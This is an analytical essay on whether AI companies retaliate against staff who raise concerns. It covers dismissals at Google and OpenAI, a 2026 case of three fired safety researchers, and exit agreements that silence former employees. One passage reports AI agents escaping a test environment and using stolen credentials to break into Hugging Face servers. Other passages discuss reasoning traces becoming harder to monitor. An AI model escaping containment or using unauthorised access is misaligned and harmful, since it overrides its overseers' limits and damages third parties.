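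Documents from before the dispute are more reliable than those written once both sides expect a lawsuit. Murray's supervisor had given him a very strong review a couple of months before recommending his removal. A critical review written after a complaint is weaker evidence for the company than one written before it, though it could still be accurate. Drafts and calendar entries can show when managers first discussed the dismissal and who took part.

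An employer that changes its explanation may be covering up the real one. But a company often keeps its first statement to a single sentence for privacy, so readers need to distinguish a changed explanation from added detail. A company that first says "she resigned" and later says "we dismissed her for misconduct" has changed its explanation, while one that says "he broke our policies" and later describes which policies has only added detail.

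### Three dismissals at Google

| Person and date | What the person had criticised | The company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google, December 2020 | The risks of large language models, and Google's record on diversity | She resigned, and an email she sent was inconsistent with a manager's role |
| Margaret Mitchell, Google, February 2021 | Google's treatment of Gebru | She moved confidential files out of the company |
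| Satrajit Chatterjee, Google, 2022 | Google's claims about designing chips with AI | He made baseless accusations of fraud |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, April 2024 | OpenAI's security against theft | He leaked sensitive information |
| Pavel Izmailov, OpenAI, April 2024 | Not publicly known | He leaked information |
| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI, January 2026 | Sexual content in ChatGPT | She discriminated against a male employee |

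Gebru and Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In November 2020 a manager told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google did not meet her conditions she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising the company's diversity efforts and urging colleagues to stop writing documents about them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, because parts of that email were inconsistent with its expectations of a manager. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her.

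Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the authors had submitted the paper a day before its deadline instead of allowing two weeks for review, and that it ignored relevant research. Colleagues replied that people often submitted papers at short notice. If so, Google enforced the rule selectively, which is a reason to doubt its account of the dispute over the paper. But Google cited the email, not the late submission, as its reason for ending Gebru's employment immediately.

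The email may also have given her a stronger legal claim than the paper. Federal civil rights law protects employees who oppose discrimination at work, whereas a paper about the flaws of language models does not report a crime. Google could answer that it objected only to a manager telling colleagues to stop work. Its records might show whether it would have removed another manager for that.

After Gebru left, Mitchell used an automated script to search her own work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February. It said she had taken confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequality and about Gebru's dismissal.

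According to a leaked document that Vice described in 2021, Google dismissed 36 people in 2020 for security violations, and most of the allegations that year involved mishandling confidential information. This gives Google's side some support, because the company dismissed other people for this kind of breach, but the figure does not show how many did something similar and kept their jobs. Employees who look for evidence of mistreatment may also break a company rule in the process, as Mitchell did, and so give their employer grounds to dismiss them. American courts sometimes protect people who copy documents to support a claim, but they consider how much the person took and whether it was relevant.

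Chatterjee's case has the fullest public record, because he sued. His *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (Chatterjee, 2023) gives only his side but quotes many of Google's emails. His team's job included judging whether Google could sell a method for laying out computer chips with AI. A 2020 Google paper described the results as "superhuman or comparable". Chatterjee's team found that an older method did as well or better, and that more than a third of the test runs of one commercial competitor had failed and nobody had investigated why. Google was discussing a cloud computing deal worth about $120 million with a chip-software company, and he warned managers that overstating the results to that company could amount to fraud.

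In April 2021 Google gave him a written warning for raising concerns unprofessionally, including "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct". The warning lowered his performance rating and pay and ruled out promotion that year. The manager who delivered it had earlier defended him in an email that described "a skeptical researcher rationally worried" about overselling the technology.

In March 2022 an internal committee refused to let Chatterjee's team publish its results. He said he would take the matter to the chief executive and the board, and Google fired him. His complaint dates the dismissal to 23 May, which must be wrong because he had sued on 6 May. Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023) gives March, which would mean that Google acted within days of the threat. But Chatterjee had been raising the same concerns since 2020, so the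 timing adds little evidence that Google fired him for raising them. The warning letter is much stronger evidence, because Google named the fraud allegation in it as a reason for punishing him.

Google said it had dismissed Chatterjee for cause, and it stood by the chip research. Anna Goldie, who led the project with Azalia Mirhoseini, told the New York Times in 2022 that he had asked to manage it in 2019, that they had refused, and that he could not back up his later criticisms. The written warning also accused him of calling the project a "train wreck" and a "tire fire", which he denies. *Nature*, which had published a later version of the paper, attached a cautionary note to it in 2023. In 2024, after an investigation, it removed the note and published an addendum.

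The legal dispute does not depend on who is right about the science, because Chatterjee could be wrong about the chips and still have had reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Google's best defence is that it punished him for how he treated colleagues, and would have done so even if he had never mentioned fraud. Chatterjee alleges that two other people in the same email discussion made less professional comments and were not reprimanded. If a court agreed that their behaviour was comparable, Google's defence would be much weaker.

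He also had to present his scientific objection as an allegation of crime. Unfair comparisons between algorithms are not illegal in themselves, so his lawsuit relies on laws against securities fraud, wire fraud and theft by false pretences. A researcher who had politely called the comparison misleading might have had less legal protection, though he might also have annoyed fewer people. In July 2023 a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss his claims. At such an early stage a judge generally assumes that the allegations are true, so the decision is not evidence that they are.

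### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that the company was badly protected against foreign theft of its models and secrets, and he later sent it to some board members. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises his account of what followed. He says the personnel department gave him a formal warning. Several months later, he says, OpenAI fired him over a different document and told him that without the memo he would have received only another warning.

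If OpenAI did tell him this, it came close to admitting that the memo contributed to his firing, and it could hardly argue that it would have fired him anyway. But the claim rests on his recollection, and OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

The two sides also disagree about the timing of a security incident. Aschenbrenner says a major incident happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo, and that he then sent the memo to the board. OpenAI says it had dealt with the incident and told its board about it before he joined. They may mean different incidents, and dated board papers would probably show whether they do.

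The alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that Aschenbrenner had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, according to NDTV. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He says that he had removed anything sensitive, that OpenAI had already published a similar timeline, and that sharing documents this way was normal. OpenAI could test the last claim by checking how many other employees did the same and what happened to them.

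Izmailov could be a useful comparison. OpenAI dismissed him at the same time, also for alleged leaking. Woo and Palazzolo, who broke the story for the technology news site The Information, reported that it was unclear what either man had leaked. If Izmailov shared something similar but had not criticised OpenAI's security, his dismissal would support the company's claim that it punished the leak. If he had also raised concerns, his dismissal would do little to support that claim. He had worked on both safety and reasoning, but that does not show whether he had raised concerns.

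Aschenbrenner might have lost in court even if his whole account is accurate. He had warned about poor security at a private company, and whistleblower laws at the time probably did not cover such a warning.

Less is public about Beiermeister, who was vice president of the team that writes the rules for how people may use OpenAI's products. She had told colleagues that she opposed plans for sexual content in ChatGPT, according to Futurism's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, after a leave of absence, for allegedly sexually discriminating against a male employee. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

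Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put Beiermeister's dismissal within weeks of her objections, which also concerned child safety. They present it as part of a pattern, but acknowledge that almost nobody can prove it was retaliation. The most informative fact would be when the male employee complained. If he complained before Beiermeister opposed the feature, a plot to remove her becomes less likely, though OpenAI could still have treated a minor complaint more harshly because of her opposition. How it handled similar findings against other executives would help show whether it did.

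A former xAI engineer sued in June 2026, claiming that the company fired him after he repeatedly warned about safety and bias in its chatbot Grok (Law360, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). That autumn, three more dismissed OpenAI employees said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

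### Cases that never become public

These cases are a poor guide to how often AI companies retaliate, because newspapers mostly report dismissals that someone disputes. If a company fires a researcher who leaked a document and had never raised concerns, there is usually no story. The public cases therefore overrepresent dismissals of researchers who had raised concerns. A company can also look worse than it is, since it may be unable to answer in detail without revealing private information about the employee or the colleague who complained.

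Other gaps make the problem look smaller than it is. Some researchers resign before the company can dismiss them, and some accept money in return for silence. Sayidali and colleagues report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by not signing an exit agreement. Chatterjee's written warning, which affected his pay and promotion, would probably have stayed private if Google had not later fired him. Many researchers may have stopped complaining after similar warnings, in which case there would be no public record of the retaliation.

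Few people can afford to litigate until a court decides. Murray had a strong recent review, a jury verdict and a unanimous Supreme Court ruling, and his case still ended in a settlement without a final judgment in his favour. A researcher with less evidence could reasonably settle too. A settlement is poor evidence for either side, because an innocent company may pay to avoid legal costs and a guilty one may pay to keep its documents out of court.

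To measure retaliation, researchers would need to know how many employees raised concerns, how many of them the company punished, and how often it punished similar employees who had raised none. Companies have most of this information and could give it to an outside auditor without naming anyone, along with figures on how often staff broke confidentiality rules and what penalties they received. The comparison would still be imperfect, since people willing to challenge their managers may also be more willing to break rules.

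The public cases support a narrower claim, that AI companies have dismissed people soon after serious disagreements about research, security or products, and that in several cases the stated reason was closely related to the disagreement. Google objected to Gebru's email about diversity, to Mitchell's search for evidence about Gebru, and to Chatterjee's accusations of fraud. In such cases a company can truthfully cite a broken rule even if the criticism also contributed to the dismissal. No public ruling has found that any of the six dismissals in the table was retaliation. The evidence of retaliation is strongest in Chatterjee's case, where Google, in its own letter, connected the punishment to what he reported, and weakest in Izmailov's, where it is not clear that he had raised a concern.

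The cases also offer a little evidence on whether concentration makes dismissal worse. Gebru published the disputed paper in March 2021 and founded a research institute with foundation money. Mitchell joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and Aschenbrenner started an investment fund. The engineer who sued xAI now heads a think tank on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Izmailov later worked at Anthropic. All five continued their careers, but only Izmailov, who is not known to have criticised OpenAI publicly, joined another frontier developer. The others may not have wanted to. They were also unusually well known, and a less known junior researcher might have found it much harder to get funding or another job.

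## The three OpenAI dismissals of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face. The agents did this to get information for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

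Members of Congress asked OpenAI on 10 August for the logs of the incident. OpenAI replied on 31 August without them, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote back that the reply was "insufficient" (Casar, 2026). He also said in a statement that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on that investigation. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers say they were doing their jobs, which they say required them to talk to outsiders.

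### The researchers and the sequence of events

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the open letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni published after their dismissal, describes what each of them did at the company. Tomek Korbak, who had previously worked at Anthropic, studied chain-of-thought monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading its reasoning traces. He had helped look into why this had become harder with OpenAI's Astra models, and he was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, also worked on monitorability and took part in the investigation. Jasmine Wang, who had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The three had started a cross-industry paper on monitorability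 before any of them joined OpenAI.

On 1 September, The Information published an article about a secret technique in Astra. The technique reportedly improved the model's performance but made its reasoning steps less visible to people. OpenAI suspected a leak and set out to trace it.

The fullest account of what followed is a later Wall Street Journal report, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarised on 23 October. In September, OpenAI security staff met with the researchers, and each was asked to unlock a private phone and then show any chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. It found that some of them had been messaging him, reportedly using disappearing messages. California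 law generally bars employers from asking to see employees' personal messages but makes an exception for misconduct investigations, so the request was not necessarily unlawful.

The Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. Free Press Journal gives the same date for the dismissals, though they may have happened slightly earlier. The initial allegation was that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said that day that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

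On 8 October, the researchers published their letter to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. They asked the company to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside it, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI responded on 9 October that an internal investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and praised the three for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas".

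On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. According to *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026), they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep a pause on the company's most capable models until there was independent oversight.

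By early December, no reply to this letter, lawsuit by the researchers, or official inquiry into their dismissal had become public. OpenAI may have replied privately. It took three weeks to answer Casar's August letter, and his office posted that reply online. But members of Congress writing on their own cannot force a company to answer.

### The allegations and the answers

OpenAI has publicly described the misconduct only in general terms, telling Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, without saying what they were. The more specific allegations below come from either the Journal's account or the researchers' descriptions of what OpenAI told them.

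| Issue | What OpenAI reportedly suspected or said | The researchers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| The article about Astra | Someone had leaked details of the design, and the company investigated the three | None of them was the source, and they do not know who was |
| Messages to Greenblatt | They had passed on details of model designs | They never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company |
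| Contact with METR | Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
| Work with other companies on readable reasoning | Balesni says OpenAI dismissed him for speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and executives knew about the work, he checked in with his managers, and he removed sensitive details before sharing materials |
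| An executive's email | Wang says OpenAI told her that she had accessed it | She had permission for recruiting work and had asked for its removal. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI has not publicly accused the three of being the article's source. They argue that they had no reason to leak, because the article undermined their efforts to get several companies to limit designs that people cannot monitor. That is plausible, since companies are unlikely to discuss their plans with someone they think will give them to a reporter. But a researcher who had lost the argument inside OpenAI might have hoped that publicity would stop the design, so the motive is too uncertain to settle who leaked.

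The dispute over confidential information may partly be about what counts as confidential. Balesni removed sensitive details, which implies that he did share some material based on his work at OpenAI. Even if he removed every technical detail, he may still have revealed confidential information. For example, if an employee proposes that all companies avoid a certain kind of design, an expert at another company might guess that OpenAI is considering it. Balesni and OpenAI could therefore honestly disagree about whether he shared anything confidential.

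Korbak's contact with METR raises a similar problem. OpenAI says the three broke "clear policies", while their letter says the company was developing policies "in real time" during an unprecedented investigation. Both could be accurate if OpenAI had a clear general rule against disclosing secrets but no settled procedure for what an investigator from METR could hear. Korbak also says he received his explanation only orally. OpenAI's public comments did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

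Wang agrees that she opened the executive's email. According to the letter, the executive's messages appeared in her inbox with nothing to show whom each was for, and she could not remove the access herself. If the records support this, the email alone is a weak reason to dismiss her, since the IT department had caused the problem and she reported her mistake. OpenAI's reference to a number of violations suggests it may have had other reasons. The letter also mentions a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which the three say OpenAI never raised with them.

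### Applying the tests for retaliation

Nobody disputes that OpenAI punished the three. The company would find it hard to argue that it did not know about their concerns, because it praised their willingness to speak up. It is less clear that the law protected what they said, because someone who warns that a model's reasoning is becoming harder to read is not necessarily reporting a crime. The main factual question is whether their concerns contributed to the dismissals.

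The timing is slight evidence in OpenAI's favour. Its investigation followed a press report about a secret design, and no one has shown that it followed a new complaint from the researchers. The time between their warnings and their dismissal is of little use as evidence, because raising concerns was part of their daily work.

OpenAI's explanations have also been fairly consistent. It referred to the handling of sensitive information on both 1 and 9 October, and the private explanations the researchers describe all fit within that category. This looks more like added detail than a changed story. However, "sensitive information" could cover almost any contact between a safety researcher and an outsider, so the consistency means little until OpenAI gives specifics.

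How OpenAI chose whom to investigate also matters. Three people who had campaigned for the same cause lost their jobs together, apparently for three different kinds of conduct. OpenAI may have wanted to get rid of them and looked for reasons. But they, Korbak especially, worked on the subject of the leaked article, so they would have been natural suspects in an honest investigation too.

The breaches are better evidence if such breaches are rare among employees. Suppose a search of any employee's phone and mailbox had an 80 percent chance of finding a breach of the information rules. Searches of three employees would find breaches by all three about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and OpenAI could probably justify dismissing almost anyone it chose to search. If the chance were 20 percent, searches would find breaches by all three less than 1 percent of the time (0.2³ = 0.008), and the three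 would look unusually careless. These percentages are invented, and the three employees' breaches would probably not be independent because they worked together, but OpenAI's records might show which case is closer to the truth.

For each researcher there is a different comparison that would help show whether the concerns mattered:

- Would OpenAI have dismissed Korbak if he had told METR something equally sensitive that made the company look good?
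- Would it have dismissed an employee who sent similar edited materials to a commercial partner instead of a safety group?
- Would it have dismissed a recruiter who opened the same email by accident and reported it as quickly as Wang says she did?

On the public evidence, Korbak has the strongest case that his safety work contributed to his dismissal. If his account of the meeting is accurate, OpenAI named his contact with a safety evaluator as the reason. That would not prove retaliation, because the company could have objected to a particular secret he disclosed or to the channel he used. Wang's dismissal looks the harshest if her account is right, but the reason OpenAI gave her has the least to do with safety.

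### The best case for OpenAI

A new way of building a model can be worth a great deal of money, and an outsider can pass it on in one conversation. Some details of Astra had evidently already got out. A company in that position would be negligent not to investigate, and any security team would worry if it discovered that employees with access to such details were using disappearing messages to talk to an outside researcher. Spying is a realistic concern for OpenAI too. Free Press Journal reports the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met.

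Giving outside evaluators access also makes internal discipline more important. OpenAI can only let METR examine sensitive systems if it can trust its own staff to keep to whatever limits the two organisations have agreed. An employee who privately decides to share more with METR, or with a friend at another non-profit, takes that decision away from the company, even if the motive is good.

The three had some warning, since OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 after he shared a document with outside researchers. Many other employees had criticised the pace of AI development and, as far as is known, kept their jobs. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing the frontier. OpenAI's leaders had also expressed some of the same worries in public. The letter quotes Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, as calling monitorability "fragile and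 unfortunately trending in a negative direction". It therefore seems unlikely that OpenAI dismissed the three merely for sharing his concern.

OpenAI may also have good reasons for keeping the details private. It would have trouble describing a leaked design without disclosing more of it, and a detailed public accusation might damage the researchers' careers or lead to a defamation claim.

### The best case for the researchers

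OpenAI had given at least two of the three employees jobs that required outside contact. METR needed someone at the company to explain what had happened in order to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had to speak to people at other organisations to negotiate commitments between companies. He says senior people supported this work and that he kept his managers informed. If so, OpenAI could have told him to stop or warned him before dismissing him.

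The company also had a possible motive, because a commitment to keep reasoning readable could prevent it from using designs that make its models more capable. This was reportedly the trade-off in Astra. Pachocki has agreed that there is a problem, but OpenAI may still not have wanted to be bound by an agreement with its rivals. Balesni says he believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

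By itself, their use of Signal is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Many people turn on disappearing messages for privacy, and safety researchers often know each other from earlier jobs, so some of the conversations may have had nothing to do with OpenAI. But when work messages delete themselves, no one can check whether an employee followed the rules. The missing messages would hurt whichever side had to prove what they contained. If a court applied the contributing-factor test, OpenAI might have to use whatever messages survived to prove that it would have dismissed the three anyway.

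The public statements of the three also leave gaps. The three say they acted within the "norms" of the time, which is a weaker claim than having followed every written rule. Balesni's discussions with board members and executives do not establish that anyone approved the particular materials he shared. OpenAI could rebut the whole defence with one message in which an employee disclosed something plainly secret, but it has not made one public.

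### Records that would decide the dispute

Most of the evidence is at OpenAI, and an outside investigator could examine it without publishing any trade secrets. The most useful records would be:

- **The scope of the leak investigation.** If OpenAI also inspected the phones of executives and engineers who knew about the Astra design, it is harder to argue that it targeted critics.
- **Dated versions of the rules on outside contact.** These would show whether the policy that Korbak allegedly broke existed when he spoke to METR.
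- **The agreement with METR and Korbak's messages to its staff.** METR may be able to confirm whether he told its investigators anything outside their remit, unless the agreement prevents it from saying so.
- **Balesni's materials before and after he edited them.** His managers' replies would show how much they knew and whether they objected.
- **IT records for the executive's mailbox.** A request from Wang to remove her access, dated before she opened the email, would support an important part of her account.
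- **Penalties for similar breaches by other employees.** A record of warnings for the same conduct would count heavily against OpenAI, and a record of dismissals would count in its favour.

Greenblatt could also describe what he learned from the three, although he might be reluctant if it exposed them to further claims. Signal deletes disappearing messages from both people's phones, so he may not have copies either.

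### Effects on the employees who stayed

The researchers say that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They argue in their letter that if normal conduct can become grounds for sudden dismissal within a month, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. In a post that Forlini quotes, Wang warned employees that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

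These claims are plausible and come from people who know the company well, but all three are in a dispute with it. No survey of the remaining staff is public, and none of the published accounts shows a particular employee withholding a warning or cancelling a meeting with an evaluator because of the dismissals. The three do not say how many former colleagues told them they were afraid.

A little evidence points the other way. Forlini describes a continuing debate about the dismissals inside OpenAI, so employees were evidently still willing to argue about them. OpenAI denies abandoning its safety commitments, as Huo reports, and said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The evaluator agreements that followed in November are a better guide to its intentions than either side's statements in October. But neither these agreements nor the internal debate shows whether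 an employee would volunteer an embarrassing fact to an outsider.

According to the House Democrats' letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face incident that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The letter, citing the New York Times, says executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If those two employees still work at OpenAI and have had normal pay and promotions since, that would support the company's claim that it does not punish people for raising concerns. But if executives ignored the warning, the employees' experience would not reassure colleagues much, since people also stop raising concerns when nothing comes of it.

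Outsiders could look for a chilling effect by counting OpenAI's safety papers with outside co-authors before and after October 2026, and comparing the change with that at other frontier developers. Papers take months to appear, so any fall would show up late. OpenAI could measure the effect sooner by counting employees' requests for permission to speak to outsiders and the concerns they raise through internal channels. An anonymous survey by an outside body would help to interpret these figures, because a fall in reported concerns could also mean that there was less to report. OpenAI presumably wants employees to stop sharing trade secrets, but the chilling effect would do damage if they also stopped sharing information that an evaluator is entitled to.

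The company could reduce that damage, without discussing the three employees, by issuing the clear written rules requested in the letter. Employees who do not know what their colleagues did wrong will tend to avoid anything similar, including talking to METR, working with other companies and using Signal. With clear rules, they would know which of these are still safe. The rules would help even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three.

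### Depending on permission to speak

The dispute also exposes a weakness in outside evaluation. Even an evaluator that takes no payment from AI companies, like METR, relies on the companies' employees to explain what records mean, mention records it has not asked for and point out mistakes. If employees can lose their jobs over how they talk to the evaluator, they have a reason to answer only what they are asked. The evaluator and the readers of its report may never find out what was left out.

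Formal access would not fully replace these conversations. According to the researchers' letter, Altman publicly committed in September to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Evaluators could then read documents and attend meetings, but employees would still decide how frankly to speak. They would need to know that OpenAI could not punish them later for honestly answering a question within the evaluator's remit.

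Outside researchers like Greenblatt are in a weaker position. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that he had a formal role in evaluating the Astra design. Outsiders without such a role often learn about a company's work through friends and former colleagues, and the company can end those conversations by disciplining its own staff, without refusing the outsider anything. These informal conversations are risky for the company, which cannot see what its employees disclose, and for the employees, who cannot be sure what it will tolerate.

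The small number of frontier developers makes this harder to avoid. A commitment to keep reasoning readable will be fragile if even one of the five declines to join, because the others would fear losing ground to it. Researchers therefore have to discuss the commitment with competitors, and they can easily reveal their own company's plans when they do. Korbak had worked for one of those competitors, and Balesni and Wang had worked for organisations that test OpenAI's models. Their contacts made them well suited to the work, but also obvious suspects once OpenAI was looking for a leak.

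## Removing contract terms that keep employees silent

A researcher who fears dismissal might plan to speak up after leaving, but a contract can prevent that too. Five kinds of term matter most: confidentiality, non-disparagement, forfeiture of equity, compulsory arbitration and secrecy about the agreement itself. Some are in the employment contract, and others are in an exit agreement that the researcher is offered on leaving, often in return for severance pay.

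### How each term works

A confidentiality clause forbids employees from disclosing the company's non-public information, usually even after they leave. Every developer needs one, but a clause that covers all non-public information stops employees from revealing failed safety tests as well as training methods.

A non-disparagement clause restricts even true criticism that reveals nothing secret, so it can block statements that a confidentiality clause would allow. For example, a former employee could breach a non-disparagement clause by agreeing with a newspaper article that criticizes the company.

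| What a former employee wants to say | Confidentiality clause | Non-disparagement clause |
|---|---|---|
| "The company's published safety report is poor" | Allowed | Forbidden |
| "An unpublished test found the model safe" | Forbidden | Allowed |
| "An unpublished test found the model dangerous, and managers ignored it" | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Forfeiture of equity makes both clauses easier to enforce, because the company can cancel a former employee's shares, and the former employee then has to sue to get them back. Otherwise, the company has to sue the former employee and prove a breach, probably in public.

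A compulsory arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper for both sides, but it has no jury, little chance of appeal and usually no public record. Outsiders can read Google's warning letter to Satrajit Chatterjee only because he sued in open court. In March 2025, Meta used arbitration to enforce a non-disparagement clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, and an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting her critical memoir about the company.

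A secrecy clause forbids the employee to reveal the agreement's terms or even its existence. Job applicants then cannot find out what they will have to sign when they leave, and departing staff cannot compare offers. It also misleads the public, because a former employee who has promised silence looks the same as one with no complaints.

### Why shares in a private company are hard to risk

Technology companies pay staff partly in equity, which vests (becomes the employee's own) over a period of employment. Start-up employees often accept lower starting salaries in exchange for shares that may later be worth millions of dollars, according to Business Insider. Taking back vested equity therefore means taking back pay for work already done.

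Employees of a public company can sell their shares as they vest, but a private company's shares have no open market. Its staff usually have to wait for a sale arranged by the company, which may decide who can take part. A company can therefore leave a critic with shares that are hard to sell, even if it never cancels anyone's equity.

In an invented example, a researcher earns $300,000 a year and has $2 million in vested equity. If the company is private and the researcher has sold nothing, forfeiture would cost nearly seven years' salary. At a public company, a researcher who had already sold four fifths of the shares would risk $400,000, or 16 months' salary. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so its staff should find it easier to sell once any restrictions on early sales end. OpenAI is still private.

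### The OpenAI exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement, putting nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk. On 17 May, the news site Vox reported that the agreement banned departing staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed was a breach (quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

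Companies often give departing employees severance pay in exchange for a promise of silence, but OpenAI offered only the equity they had already earned. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Vox then published company documents. One termination letter, signed by chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, gave employees 60 days to sign a release of claims (a promise not to sue) if they wanted to keep their vested units. In April 2023, Altman had signed papers giving the holding company that managed the equity broad power to take it back. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* treats the signatures as a sign that Altman did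 know. They prove that he approved the papers, though he may not have read every clause.

Within a week of the first report, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other, and it removed the terms from its standard exit papers. The confidentiality obligations remained.

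OpenAI may well be right that it never took anyone's equity, but the threat alone could keep people quiet. An employee who thought there was a one in four chance of losing $2 million faced an expected loss of $500,000. Kokotajlo kept his equity, and Sayidali and colleagues attribute the company's retreat to media coverage, since the law gave him little protection. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune that people at OpenAI trying to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish.

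That July, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's agreements. An SEC rule prohibits companies, including private ones, from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the agency. The complaint alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to a whistleblower's reward. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make such reports. No penalty appears to have followed.

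Like OpenAI, Anthropic had such terms. In July 2024 it publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for broader changes in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous. The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

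1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, including criticism in public, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property are protected.
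4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Hilton and colleagues accept that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. Until then, they want employees to remain free to take concerns to the public.

The fourth principle is the hardest for companies to accept. An employee could misjudge whether the internal process was adequate or whether the information was safe to release. A warning about poor security might tell thieves where to look. Staff might also say less in meetings if they thought a colleague could publish their remarks.

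OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, a California law that includes such protections.

William Saunders, who signed the letter, defines trade secrets and intellectual property in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* as information about how a system works that another organisation could use to copy it. Confidential information is broader, and includes internal discussions and safety measures that give the company no competitive advantage. An employee could therefore reveal, without helping a competitor, that managers had skipped a test.

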